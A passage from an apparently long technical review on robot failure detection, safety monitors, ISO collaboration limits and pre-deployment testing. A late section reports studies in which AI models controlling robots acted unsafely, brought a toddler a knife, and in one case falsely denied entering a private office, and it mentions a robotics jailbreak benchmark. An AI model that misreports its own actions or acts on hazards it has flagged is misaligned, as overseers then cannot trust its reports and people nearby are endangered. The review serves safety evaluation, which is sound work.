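Another signal is disagreement between several actions that the policy generates for the same situation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called FIPER that uses this signal. FIPER measures the entropy of the actions, which is low if they form a few tight groups and high if they are scattered. It uses entropy because large differences alone don't indicate a problem. For example, a robot that can start with any of three blocks may generate three very different movements. FIPER raises an alarm only if the entropy is high and the camera images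 also differ from those in successful attempts.

In *SAFE*'s tests, generating ten actions instead of one slowed two VLAs by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this slowdown by comparing the overlapping parts of consecutive plans and measuring how unusual the policy's internal activity is. But a policy's plans can agree with each other and still be wrong, like GPT-5's estimates for the T-shaped block.

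A world model provides a third signal, because the robot can compare the model's prediction with what happens. If the model wrongly predicts a successful grasp, as in WorldOracle, the next real image will show an empty gripper. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that follows a plan while the predicted future matches reality and replans when it doesn't.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a world model's predictions to a network that scores the whole attempt so far. The network learned only from whether each attempt eventually succeeded. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag, was 78% on simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps. The best alternative reached 64%. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which a robot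 in use could not do in advance.

### Adding force to the prediction

Force measurements can reveal a problem before it is visible. In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict both images and forces from a robot's planned movements. A second network then estimates whether an anomaly, such as jamming or loss of contact, will occur within the next 1.7 seconds. The researchers recorded 2,852 attempts at 18 tasks, including plugging in connectors and wiping bowls, and marked when each anomaly began.

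With images alone, balanced accuracy was 69% on familiar tasks and 67% on new ones. Adding the planned movements lowered both figures slightly, but adding force as well raised them to 77% and 71%. Two wiping movements can look the same even when only one keeps the cloth pressed against the bowl.

The results for new tasks came after further training on ten recordings of each task. Without that training, balanced accuracy was 62%. That is the fairer figure to compare with the SAFE detector, which also had no further training and fell from 72% on familiar tasks to 50% on new ones, no better than guessing.

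Qiao and colleagues also used the warnings to choose between actions. A π0.5 policy proposed eight movements at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. Over 540 trials, the success rate rose from 52.6% to 61.5%, with the largest gains in wiping and in following a fixed path. The robot chose a new movement only every 20 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, so it would still need a fast slip detector.

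### Detection rates, false alarms and warning times

Many studies report only balanced accuracy, which can hide large differences. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which introduced the detector FAIL-Detect, gives an average of about 76% in simulation, using the best result for each version. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks the relationships between objects that matter for a task and reports 73.4% on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. FIPER's results with two different thresholds show what such averages can conceal:

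| Detector and test | Balanced accuracy | Problems detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, stricter threshold | 78% | 72% of failures | 16% of successes | 47% of the time limit used |
| FIPER, more sensitive threshold | 78% | 91% of failures | 35% of successes | 30% of the time limit used |
| MAIA, familiar tasks | 77% | 46% of anomalies, in advance | – | 0.9 s before onset |
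| MAIA, new tasks | 71% | 41% of anomalies, in advance | – | 0.8 s before onset |
| SAFE in the MAIA test, familiar tasks | 72% | 18% of anomalies, in advance | – | 0.6 s before onset |
| SAFE in the MAIA test, new tasks | 50% | 10% of anomalies, in advance | – | 0.7 s before onset |

The table can't be used to rank FIPER against the others because the tasks differ. FIPER's timings also show when the alarm went off, not how long before the failure it did. The warning times in the other rows are medians for only the anomalies the detector predicted. For more than half of all anomalies, even MAIA gave no sustained warning beforehand.

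Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 50. With the more sensitive threshold, FIPER would detect about 46 failures and raise about 330 false alarms. With the stricter threshold, it would detect 36 and raise about 150. The tests deliberately included unfamiliar objects and positions, so false alarms should be rarer in a familiar warehouse. Even so, anyone who had to check every alarm would soon be tempted to ignore them.

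Newer detectors are designed to give more specific warnings. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes using a limited number of labelled moments to train a detector to identify when a failure begins. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method meant to predict the type of failure as well, which would help a robot choose between tightening its grip and stopping.

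### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Every monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Conformal prediction sets one from past data with a stated error rate. Suppose a robot makes nine successful lifts, and the largest residuals, in newton metres, are:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8, 4.4 and 5.9

For $n$ lifts and a permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where

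$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a rate of 20%, $k$ = 8, so the threshold is 4.4 newton metres. A tenth successful lift under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. Its residual exceeds 4.4 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

For a rate of 10%, the threshold is 5.9. For 5%, $k$ = 10, but there are only nine values, so the robot needs at least 19 lifts. Detectors such as SAFE and FIPER can use a version whose threshold changes during the task, because scores often rise as a normal attempt progresses.

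The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful attempts, not failures that the monitor misses. It also requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the new attempt comes from the same mix of objects, movements and surroundings as the calibration attempts.

Suppose the warehouse switches to heavier cartons, and the residual in every normal lift rises by 2 newton metres. Seven of the nine original lifts would exceed the threshold, for a false alarm rate of 78% instead of 20%. Moving the robot to a site where it works more slowly and normal residuals halve is more dangerous because nobody notices the change. There will be fewer false alarms, but a real fault may stay below the threshold.

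FIPER shows how easily practice departs from the theory. The guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply to the more sensitive threshold in the table, which Römer and colleagues preferred because it gave earlier warnings. For the two real tasks, they calibrated on only ten attempts each, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below about 9%. They also trained the part that recognises unusual images on the same attempts. The proof strictly doesn't allow this, but they report that it worked well.

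Other researchers are trying to make detectors less sensitive to such changes. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE and changes the training and calibration data to prepare the detector for new images and instructions. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a predictor that first uses the opening image and instruction to estimate how a task differs from familiar ones. Neither approach makes an old calibration valid for a new site, so the safest course is to collect new successful attempts there.

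### Or's test of simple and combined monitors

A monitor that combines several signals is not necessarily better than a simple one. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, June 2026) compared several monitors on recordings of PushT, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. The test used 700 normal movement sequences of 3.2 seconds each and 5,250 altered ones. There were six kinds of alteration, such as delaying the pusher's positions or reversing the order of its goals, at five strengths.

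The simple baseline used five small neural networks to predict the pusher's next position from its current position and goal. It scored each sequence by the largest difference between the networks' average prediction and the position in the sequence. An altered sequence scored higher than a normal one 98.2% of the time. For a combined monitor, which took the highest of three scores, the figure was 95.7%. One of those three scores measured only how abruptly the pusher moved, and its figure was 59.2%. Including it could raise the scores of normal sequences more than those of altered ones.

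The test suited the baseline, as Or acknowledges, because each change affected either the positions or the goals but not both, which creates the kind of mismatch the baseline measures. Or's company works on checking robot trajectories, so reporting that a simple method beat the more elaborate one also counts in the study's favour.

The threshold was the 571st of 600 scores from normal sequences. The conformal formula gives the same rank for a 5% false alarm rate, but its guarantee doesn't apply because many of the sequences can come from the same recording. The study doesn't report how often this threshold caused false alarms on the test sequences.

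The monitors received only the positions of the pusher and its goals, and no information about the block. If the pusher missed the block and moved smoothly to its goal, its movement could look normal. The 98.2% is therefore evidence that a monitor can detect inconsistent movement data, but not that it can detect a wrong estimate of an object's position, mass or friction.

### When the checking sensor is wrong

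Sensor readings drift with temperature, humidity and use. If the torque sensor in a robot's shoulder drifts, every object seems heavier or lighter than it is. Taking a reading with an empty gripper just before each grasp, as PhysCaP does, corrects slow drift but not hysteresis, in which a sensor gives different readings for the same force depending on whether the force is rising or falling.

Jian and colleagues tested their slip detector over four months on five sensors, three of them new to the detector, without calibrating each sensor separately. The results suggest that the detector tolerates moderate ageing and differences between sensors, but four months is a short time for a machine that may handle thousands of cartons a day.

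Two monitors can also miss the same failures. If each misses 10% of failures independently, both miss only 1%, but they can both miss the same 10% if they rely on the same camera and a carton blocks its view. A monitor that reads a VLA's internal activity depends on the VLA's cameras, so adding a torque or touch sensor gives more protection than adding a second monitor of the same kind.

Someone can also interfere with a sensor deliberately. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outside magnetic field can produce false force readings in four models of magnetic tactile sensor from two manufacturers. These sensors measure how a magnet inside a soft fingertip moves under pressure, and they are popular because they are small, cheap and able to measure force in three directions. Their built-in correction removes fairly uniform fields, such as those from the earth or nearby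 electronics, but not every local field.

A reading that is too high can make a robot stop closing its gripper too soon and drop the object, while one that is too low can make it keep squeezing until the object breaks. In tests with a real robot arm and a humanoid, false readings caused a dropped object, a crushed object and a toppled vase.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose comparing touch with other measurements as a defence. When fingers press on an object, the gripper's motor usually draws more current and the fingers slow down. If the touch sensor registers a strong force without these changes, or almost no force while the motor strains, the robot should stop relying on the touch reading and switch to a cautious mode. To avoid false alarms, it should wait until the mismatch lasts for several readings. The same comparison could catch a worn or drifting sensor, but friction in the gripper's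 gears can hide small forces, so a slight error on a fragile object could still go unnoticed.

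## What keeps people safe when the robot's estimate may be wrong?

No monitor catches every wrong estimate. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Engineers therefore add safeguards meant to protect people even when an estimate is wrong. The strictest approach lets the robot act only if the action is safe in every state consistent with the evidence.

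### Checking the worst case

Or expresses this principle as a formula:

$$q(a) = \max_{s \in U}\ \max_{k}\ c_k(a, s)$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, and $U$ is the uncertainty set, which contains every state that fits the robot's measurements and their possible errors. Each $c_k$ stands for a rule, such as a payload limit, and is zero or negative when the action obeys the rule. The robot may carry out the action only if $q(a) \le 0$, which means the action breaks no rule in any state in $U$.

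For an arm with a 10 kg limit, the rule could be $c = m/10 - 1$, where $m$ is the carton's mass in kilograms. If a closed carton might weigh from 0.2 to 30 kg, $q$ is 2 and the arm may not carry it. If a trial lift narrows the range to 7.5–8.5 kg, $q$ is −0.15 and the arm may carry it. A check that used only a best guess of 8 kg would have approved the carton without the trial lift. The trial lift itself can pass the worst-case check if the arm limits its torque, because a 30 kg carton would then stay on the shelf.

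Or lists four alternatives to allowing an action. The robot can modify it (lift more slowly), block it (leave the carton alone), switch to a fallback (put down a carton it is already holding) or ask a person.

Or's main example is a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The distance it needs in order to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ the delay before it brakes and $b$ its deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, this gives 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m. If something blocks the robot's view so that it can rely on only 0.8 m of free space, it may not proceed at that speed. It could modify the action by slowing to 1 m/s, which requires only 0.76 m.

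Other checks can miss this danger. "Move to the target pallet" is a harmless instruction, so a filter for harmful requests lets it through. The low-level controller may also accept the movement if its map is outdated and shows the aisle as clear.

The worst-case check can fail if the true state lies outside $U$. Making $U$ very wide avoids this, but then the robot hardly ever moves. Someone therefore has to decide which possibilities to leave out, and Or's review does not test how well this works in practice.

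The stopping example also assumes that the obstacle stays still. The robot takes one second to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, so the robot would need 2.55 m instead of 0.95 m.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring includes the person's movement in the calculation. The robot slows or stops early enough to come to a halt before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the minimum distance as

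$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

In the table's example, an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. A laser scanner near the floor detects people's legs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
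| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| $S$ | Minimum distance | 1.86 m |

The calculation assumes that anyone nearby may walk straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, so it doesn't need to predict what the person intends to do. Someone who stops or turns away is safer than assumed. The term $C$ allows for an outstretched arm, which software misses when it treats a person as a point on the floor. The system doesn't need to recognize people either, because a safety scanner responds to anything in its field, even a carton.

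The method still depends on some estimates. If the arm carries a heavier carton than its settings allow for and takes 0.5 seconds to brake, the minimum distance grows to 2.28 m. A robot using 1.86 m would start to brake 42 cm too late. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 0.56 m more than the formula assumes. No scanner can detect a person behind a rack, so the robot has to slow down at blind corners.

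### Limits on force and pressure

A person and a robot working on the same part can't stay almost 2 m apart. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each region of the body. For steady pressing, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest or hand and 65 on the face. The specification doubles these limits for a brief impact, except on the head.

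To estimate the force of an impact, the specification treats the body as a spring:

$$F = v\sqrt{m k}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}$$

Here $v$ is the impact speed and $k$ is the stiffness of the body region. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. The robot's mass in this formula is the whole payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

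A wrong weight estimate can make contact dangerous even if the robot keeps to its speed limit. Suppose an arm with 20 kg of moving parts is carrying a carton that its software assumes weighs 2 kg. If the carton does weigh 2 kg, the arm can move at up to 0.58 m/s without exceeding the chest's impact limit of 280 newtons. If it actually weighs 10 kg, an impact at that speed produces about 337 newtons, 20% over the limit.

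A sharp payload can be dangerous even when the robot stays within its force limit, because pressure is force divided by area. A push of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per cm² through a padded surface of 10 cm², but 500 through a screwdriver tip of 0.2 cm². The specification's steady limits for the hand go up to only about 300. The arm's torque sensors register the same force in both cases, so the robot can stab someone without exceeding its force limit if the screwdriver has turned in the gripper and its tip points outwards.

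Force limits also don't protect someone's foot from a falling load. A robot that handles heavy or sharp objects therefore usually also needs guards, a separation distance, or a different way of holding the object.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed most of this specification in its 2025 edition. Part 1 covers the robot alone, and part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task program.

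In part 2, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. The introduction contrasts a small but harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The same arm could be safe carrying the tissues and dangerous carrying the bolt. Judging safety by application makes sense when the workpieces are known, but if the robot handles closed cartons, whoever assesses the risk has to plan for the heaviest carton that could arrive.

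The method for calculating separation distances is in a normative annex, which is binding. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which is guidance. Both parts of ISO (2025) also have a clause on payload settings. Part 1 adds a normative method for measuring stopping time and distance, and clauses on safety functions that limit them.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety controls only have to meet a lower standard of reliability. Class II covers the vast majority of industrial robots.

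Many of these robots fall partly or wholly outside the standard. The scope of part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare, household robots and any place open to the public or to adults who don't work there. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform that carries an arm. A care-home robot therefore needs a different standard, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. ISO (2024) has drafted a new edition, which was still unpublished in spring 2026.

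### Forecasts that allow for surprises

A robot that treats everyone nearby as if they might walk straight at it will often stop for people who are just passing. Forecasting where people are going can reduce these stops, but only if the robot can detect when the forecast is unreliable.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). Their robot gives each possible movement $a$ a probability:

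$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ measures how well the movement $a$ serves the goal the robot assumes the person has, and $\beta$ measures how closely the person is following that goal. A high $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the best movement, and the forecast spreads to other movements as $\beta$ falls.

Suppose a robot assumes that a resident is walking to the dining room:

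| Movement | $Q$ | Probability if $\beta$ = 3 | Probability if $\beta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking | 0 | 95.0% | 51% |
| Veers to one side | −1 | 4.7% | 31% |
| Turns back | −2 | 0.2% | 19% |

At first the robot is 90% confident in the higher value of $\beta$. Then the resident turns back, which is about 80 times as likely under the lower value. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in the higher value falls to about 10%, and its planner has to keep clear of much more of the corridor. The robot can make this adjustment without determining whether the resident forgot something or is avoiding a spill on the floor.

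This helps when the nurse bends down for a pen, because picking up a pen isn't on the robot's list of goals. But the forecast widens only after the first unexpected movement, so it gives no warning of a sudden stumble.

Conformal prediction can set the size of a forecast region as well as an alarm threshold. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) applies it to planning around moving people and vehicles. Suppose a robot has forecast 99 people's positions half a second ahead, and the 95th smallest error was 0.45 m. For the next person, a circle with a radius of 0.45 m around the forecast position has at least a 95% chance of containing their actual position, if conditions are the same.

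The simplest way to cover a path of ten future positions with 95% confidence overall is to cover each position with 99.5% confidence, which takes at least 199 recordings.

If a robot passes 200 people a day, ten of them could still end up outside a 95% region. Those misses could be harmful, because the region can exclude every stumble and still meet its stated rate if stumbles are rare enough. The guarantee can also fail once the robot starts using the new regions, because it may then drive closer to people, who move differently in response.

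Mirzaeedodangeh, Lindemann and colleagues (2025) address this feedback in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. Before each change to the robot's plan, their method enlarges the regions according to how strongly the change could affect people's movements. They demonstrated it in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, which is much simpler than a crowded corridor. For now, forecasts are best used to choose routes that rarely bring the robot close to people, with speed and separation monitoring still in place for when it does.

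### Needless stops and bypassed guards

Safeguards slow the robot's work. The arm in the earlier example has to slow or stop when anyone comes within 1.86 m, a zone of about 11 square metres if people can approach from all sides. If someone passes every two minutes and each stop takes 10 seconds, the robot loses 8% of its working time.

Or uses the term "false block rate" for the share of acceptable actions that a safeguard interrupts, and classes it as a usability problem. It can become a safety problem too, because people disable safeguards that get in their way. A 2006 survey by HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers permanently or temporarily bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines.

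One remedy is to slow the robot in stages instead of stopping it. At 0.5 m/s, the same arm needs a minimum distance of about 1.46 m, so it can keep working while a person passes at 1.5 m. A sensor that tracked hands reliably and reduced $C$ from 0.85 to 0.1 m would help even more, cutting the minimum distance at full speed to 1.11 m and the area to about 4 square metres. But it would have to be as dependable as the safety scanner it replaced, which is hard for a learned pose tracker to achieve. For cartons, a trial lift or checking the shipping record can narrow the uncertainty set, so that the robot blocks fewer loads it could have carried safely.

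### When stopping causes the harm

A stop can itself injure someone. The Cruise car's attempt to pull over after a crash, which dragged a woman along the road, is an example of a harmful fallback, and in that case staying put would have been better. In other cases, staying put is the problem:

| Situation | Danger of an immediate stop | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Suction gripper holding a carton in the air | The carton falls if the stop also cuts the vacuum | Stop the arm, keep the vacuum on, then lower the carton when the area below is clear |
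| Arm pressing a person against a rack | The person stays pinned | Release the force, or let someone push the arm away by hand |
| Vehicle with a person underneath | Little, compared with driving on | Stay still until someone has checked |
| Humanoid in mid-step | The robot falls if the stop cuts its power | Finish the step, put down the load and crouch |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has clauses on several of these dangers, including loss of power and people trapped inside the guarded area, and on ways to move the arm without drive power. Hardware can also help, such as a spring that holds a gripper closed or a valve that keeps a suction cup sealed for a while after the pump stops.

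The choice of fallback also depends on an estimate. A robot that wrongly estimates that nobody is underneath it may drive away as its fallback. The fallback should therefore pass the same worst-case check as any other action. If it is unclear whether the robot has trapped someone, moving and staying still may both fail the check, and by then it is too late to find a safe option.

The robot can avoid some of these situations by checking, before it starts, that it will be able to stop safely. For example, it should lift a carton over a walkway only if it can put the carton down safely from every point along the route, even if the carton is as heavy as the evidence allows. Timing also matters, and one of Or's proposed measures counts an intervention only if it comes before the robot is committed to the action.

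### Robots that fall without power

Engineers distinguish between stops that cut power at once, stops that brake first and then cut power, and stops that keep the power on. Cutting power at once is the most dependable, because no software has to work afterwards. This is usually safe for a fixed arm with brakes on its joints, but a humanoid without power falls over. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg humanoid drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 200 joules, more than a hundred times as much as an 8 kg carton falling 2 cm.

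A walking robot needs working sensors, motors and balance software to stop safely, but these can be the parts that have just failed. An unexpectedly heavy load that throws the robot off balance also makes it harder for the robot to crouch safely.

Most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, according to a report on humanoids by IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers. The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. A draft ISO standard for industrial mobile robots also excludes self-balancing machines.

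ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which experts were still reviewing before a wider vote. Novanta, a technology company that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is likely around mid-2028. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. A second part, on how to integrate such robots into a workplace, will follow.

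ISO 18646-5, a standard approved in July 2026, describes how to test how well legged robots move. 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports that Chinese experts led its development and that the tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles. But ISO (2026) states in the scope that the standard isn't intended for verifying safety requirements, so a robot can do well in these tests without showing that it stops safely near a person.

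China is also preparing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write the standards by 2028, covering both safety and performance. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including separate ones for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. The consultation is about whether to start these projects, so the requirements are not yet settled.

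Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, manufacturers and employers have to assess the risk of a fall themselves. The simplest precaution is to keep people farther away than the robot and its load could reach if it toppled.

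## How can these errors be found in tests before a robot is put to work?

A robot can pass an ordinary acceptance test even if it can't estimate weight. If it has to lift 50 closed cartons that all weigh about 8 kg, a policy that assumes 8 kg every time does as well as one that weighs each carton. To tell the two apart, testers need cartons that look the same but have different weights.

### Changing one hidden property at a time

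In a matched test, the testers keep everything the cameras can see the same and change one hidden property. They record separately what the model estimated, what the controller commanded and what happened. TouchBench's two tiers control what is visible in a similar way, but they test answers and not movements. For a robot, the tests could look like this:

| | Carton | Hammer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
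| Stays the same | Sealed carton, label, place on the shelf | Shape, colour and position | First two seconds of a walk |
| Changes | Total weight of 2, 8 or 14 kg | A hidden weight in the head or the handle | Continues, stops or turns |
| Estimate to record | Mass and its possible range | Centre of mass | Position half a second ahead and its possible range |
| Command to record | Joint torques, lifting speed | Grip point and force | Speed and braking |
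| Outcome to record | Carried, left alone or dropped | Angle the hammer turned in the grip | Smallest distance to the person |

Before touching the cartons, the robot should give the same weight estimate for all three, with a range that includes 14 kg. If the estimates differ, the robot is detecting a visible sign of the weight, such as a sagging base, and the testers need stiffer cartons. After a short trial lift, the estimates should differ, and an arm with a 10 kg limit should carry the two lighter cartons and leave the heaviest on the shelf.

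A dummy on a motorised track can stand in for the moving person. It is safer than using an actor and more exact, because an actor who knows when to stop may slow down beforehand. The robot's forecasts should be the same in every run until the dummy stops or turns. The test then measures whether the forecast allowed for a stop and how soon the robot braked. But a dummy doesn't shift its weight before a turn as a person does, so the robot lacks clues it would have in real life.

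Suppose the 14 kg carton falls. If the software still estimated 8 kg after the trial lift, the fault was in the estimate. If it estimated 14 kg and the arm carried the carton anyway, the controller failed to act on a correct estimate. The records also reveal which successes were lucky, which can't be seen from a success rate. Allen (2026), in *Acting Without Knowing*, had AI models solve virtual physics puzzles by placing a tool in a scene, and tested whether they could predict the result. Even when their actions succeeded, their predictions were often inaccurate.

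Sensors should record the outcome of a test where possible, because both AI models and human reviewers can have trouble judging it from video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the Google model finds key moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A dropped object can reach the floor in half that time. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, warns that brief contacts can be difficult to see in rendered videos.

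### What the mirror test controls for

Liu and colleagues changed the appearance of a scene while keeping the task the same, the reverse of a hidden-property test. Their benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror, has eight simulated tasks, each of which can be run with no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. In each comparison, a policy started from the same layout with the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices.

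The five policies succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of attempts without mirrors. Across the three mirror set-ups, the success rate fell by an average of 10.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 56.7 for Rex-M1 Preview, with the other policies in between.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so for two policies the researchers repeated the test with plain panels of the same shape. They counted the matched pairs in which only the mirror run or only the panel run failed. These counts give the success rates with plain panels:

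| Policy and set-up | No panel | Plain panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one panel | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two panels | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one panel | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two panels | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, the panel itself caused most of the loss. WALL-OSS lost about 42 points with the plain panel and only 4 more with the mirror. With two mirrors, the reflections mattered much more. Collisions don't fully explain this, because in at least half of the failures specific to mirrors, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the matching panel.

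A weight test needs a control like the plain panel. To change a carton's weight, someone has to open it and tape it shut again, which can crease the cardboard or leave the tape looking different. The testers should also open and reseal some cartons without changing their weight. If the robot does worse with these than with unopened cartons, some of its failures are not caused by weight.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how the robots failed. On three tasks with a mirrored tabletop, the success rate of the policy VPP2 fell from 97.8% to 4.4%, and in 95.6% of attempts its gripper closed and rose without the object. Astra's success rate stayed at 33.3%, but it lifted its gripper without the object in four of 15 attempts, up from two. These numbers are too small to prove a change, but they show how a robot could start to fail in a different way while its success rate stays the same. Testers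 could likewise record every slip in a weight test, including those after which the robot still completes the task.

### Wrong perceptions and false reports

If a robot's software can answer questions, testers should also record what it reports afterwards. In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues published tests of five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, using both text questions and a simulated robot that the models controlled. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

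A robot that enters the office because its software misreads the room has made an error of perception, which a better camera or map might prevent. If the model then denies what it believes it did, it is giving a false report, and better sensors would not correct that. The knife result is harder to classify from the count alone, because Haiku could have mistaken the knife for something else, missed the toddler, or recognised both and carried on. Testers could ask the model to name the object and the recipient before it acts, although the question might make it more careful than usual.

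The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would hand a child a knife. The comparison with text still shows that good answers in a chat are weak evidence that a model will control a robot safely.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap in 11,480 trials of six models. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. The models took hazardous actions in 14% of trials in chat and 47% when controlling a simulated arm. Models with public weights accounted for most of the increase. In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so a test that only checks whether a model recognises a hazard would have passed it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) gives an example of GPT-6 Astra recognising a household risk but not avoiding it when controlling a robot.

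Another test is to remove information and check whether the robot stops. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, describes a test called RoboSpoof, in which five models controlled a real two-armed robot. The researchers gave it dangerous tasks, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll. The models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials with clear camera images, and in 263 of 300 when the researchers blurred the images but left the objects in place. With blurred images, Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks, and the other four models attempted 97% to 100%. The models mostly continued when they could not see a danger, and a robot can lift a closed carton of unknown weight for the same reason.

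### Questions about payload limits

ASIMOV-2.0, a safety benchmark from Google DeepMind, includes questions about what a particular robot can lift. In an example from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), each arm can carry 10 kg, and the robot must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg. The model is given an image and must point to the objects that meet these limits. The version in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also rules out anything over 20 kg.

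This kind of question tests whether a model can apply a rule to the usual weights of objects. If the image showed a closed carton, the right response would be to weigh it first. A matched version of the question would pair the same image with several different true weights and give credit for asking for a measurement.

The models in the original study date from September 2025. In July 2026, DeepMind introduced a follow-up, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following physical constraints and detecting people nearby. Parada, Hansen and Xu all work at Google. A better rank also doesn't show how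 often the model would still approve a load that is too heavy.

DeepMind's newest benchmark in the series tests how well a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them. A model could score that well and still be unable to estimate a carton's weight.

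### How many trials are enough?

Ten successful lifts in a row are weak evidence that a robot is reliable. If it fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
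|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

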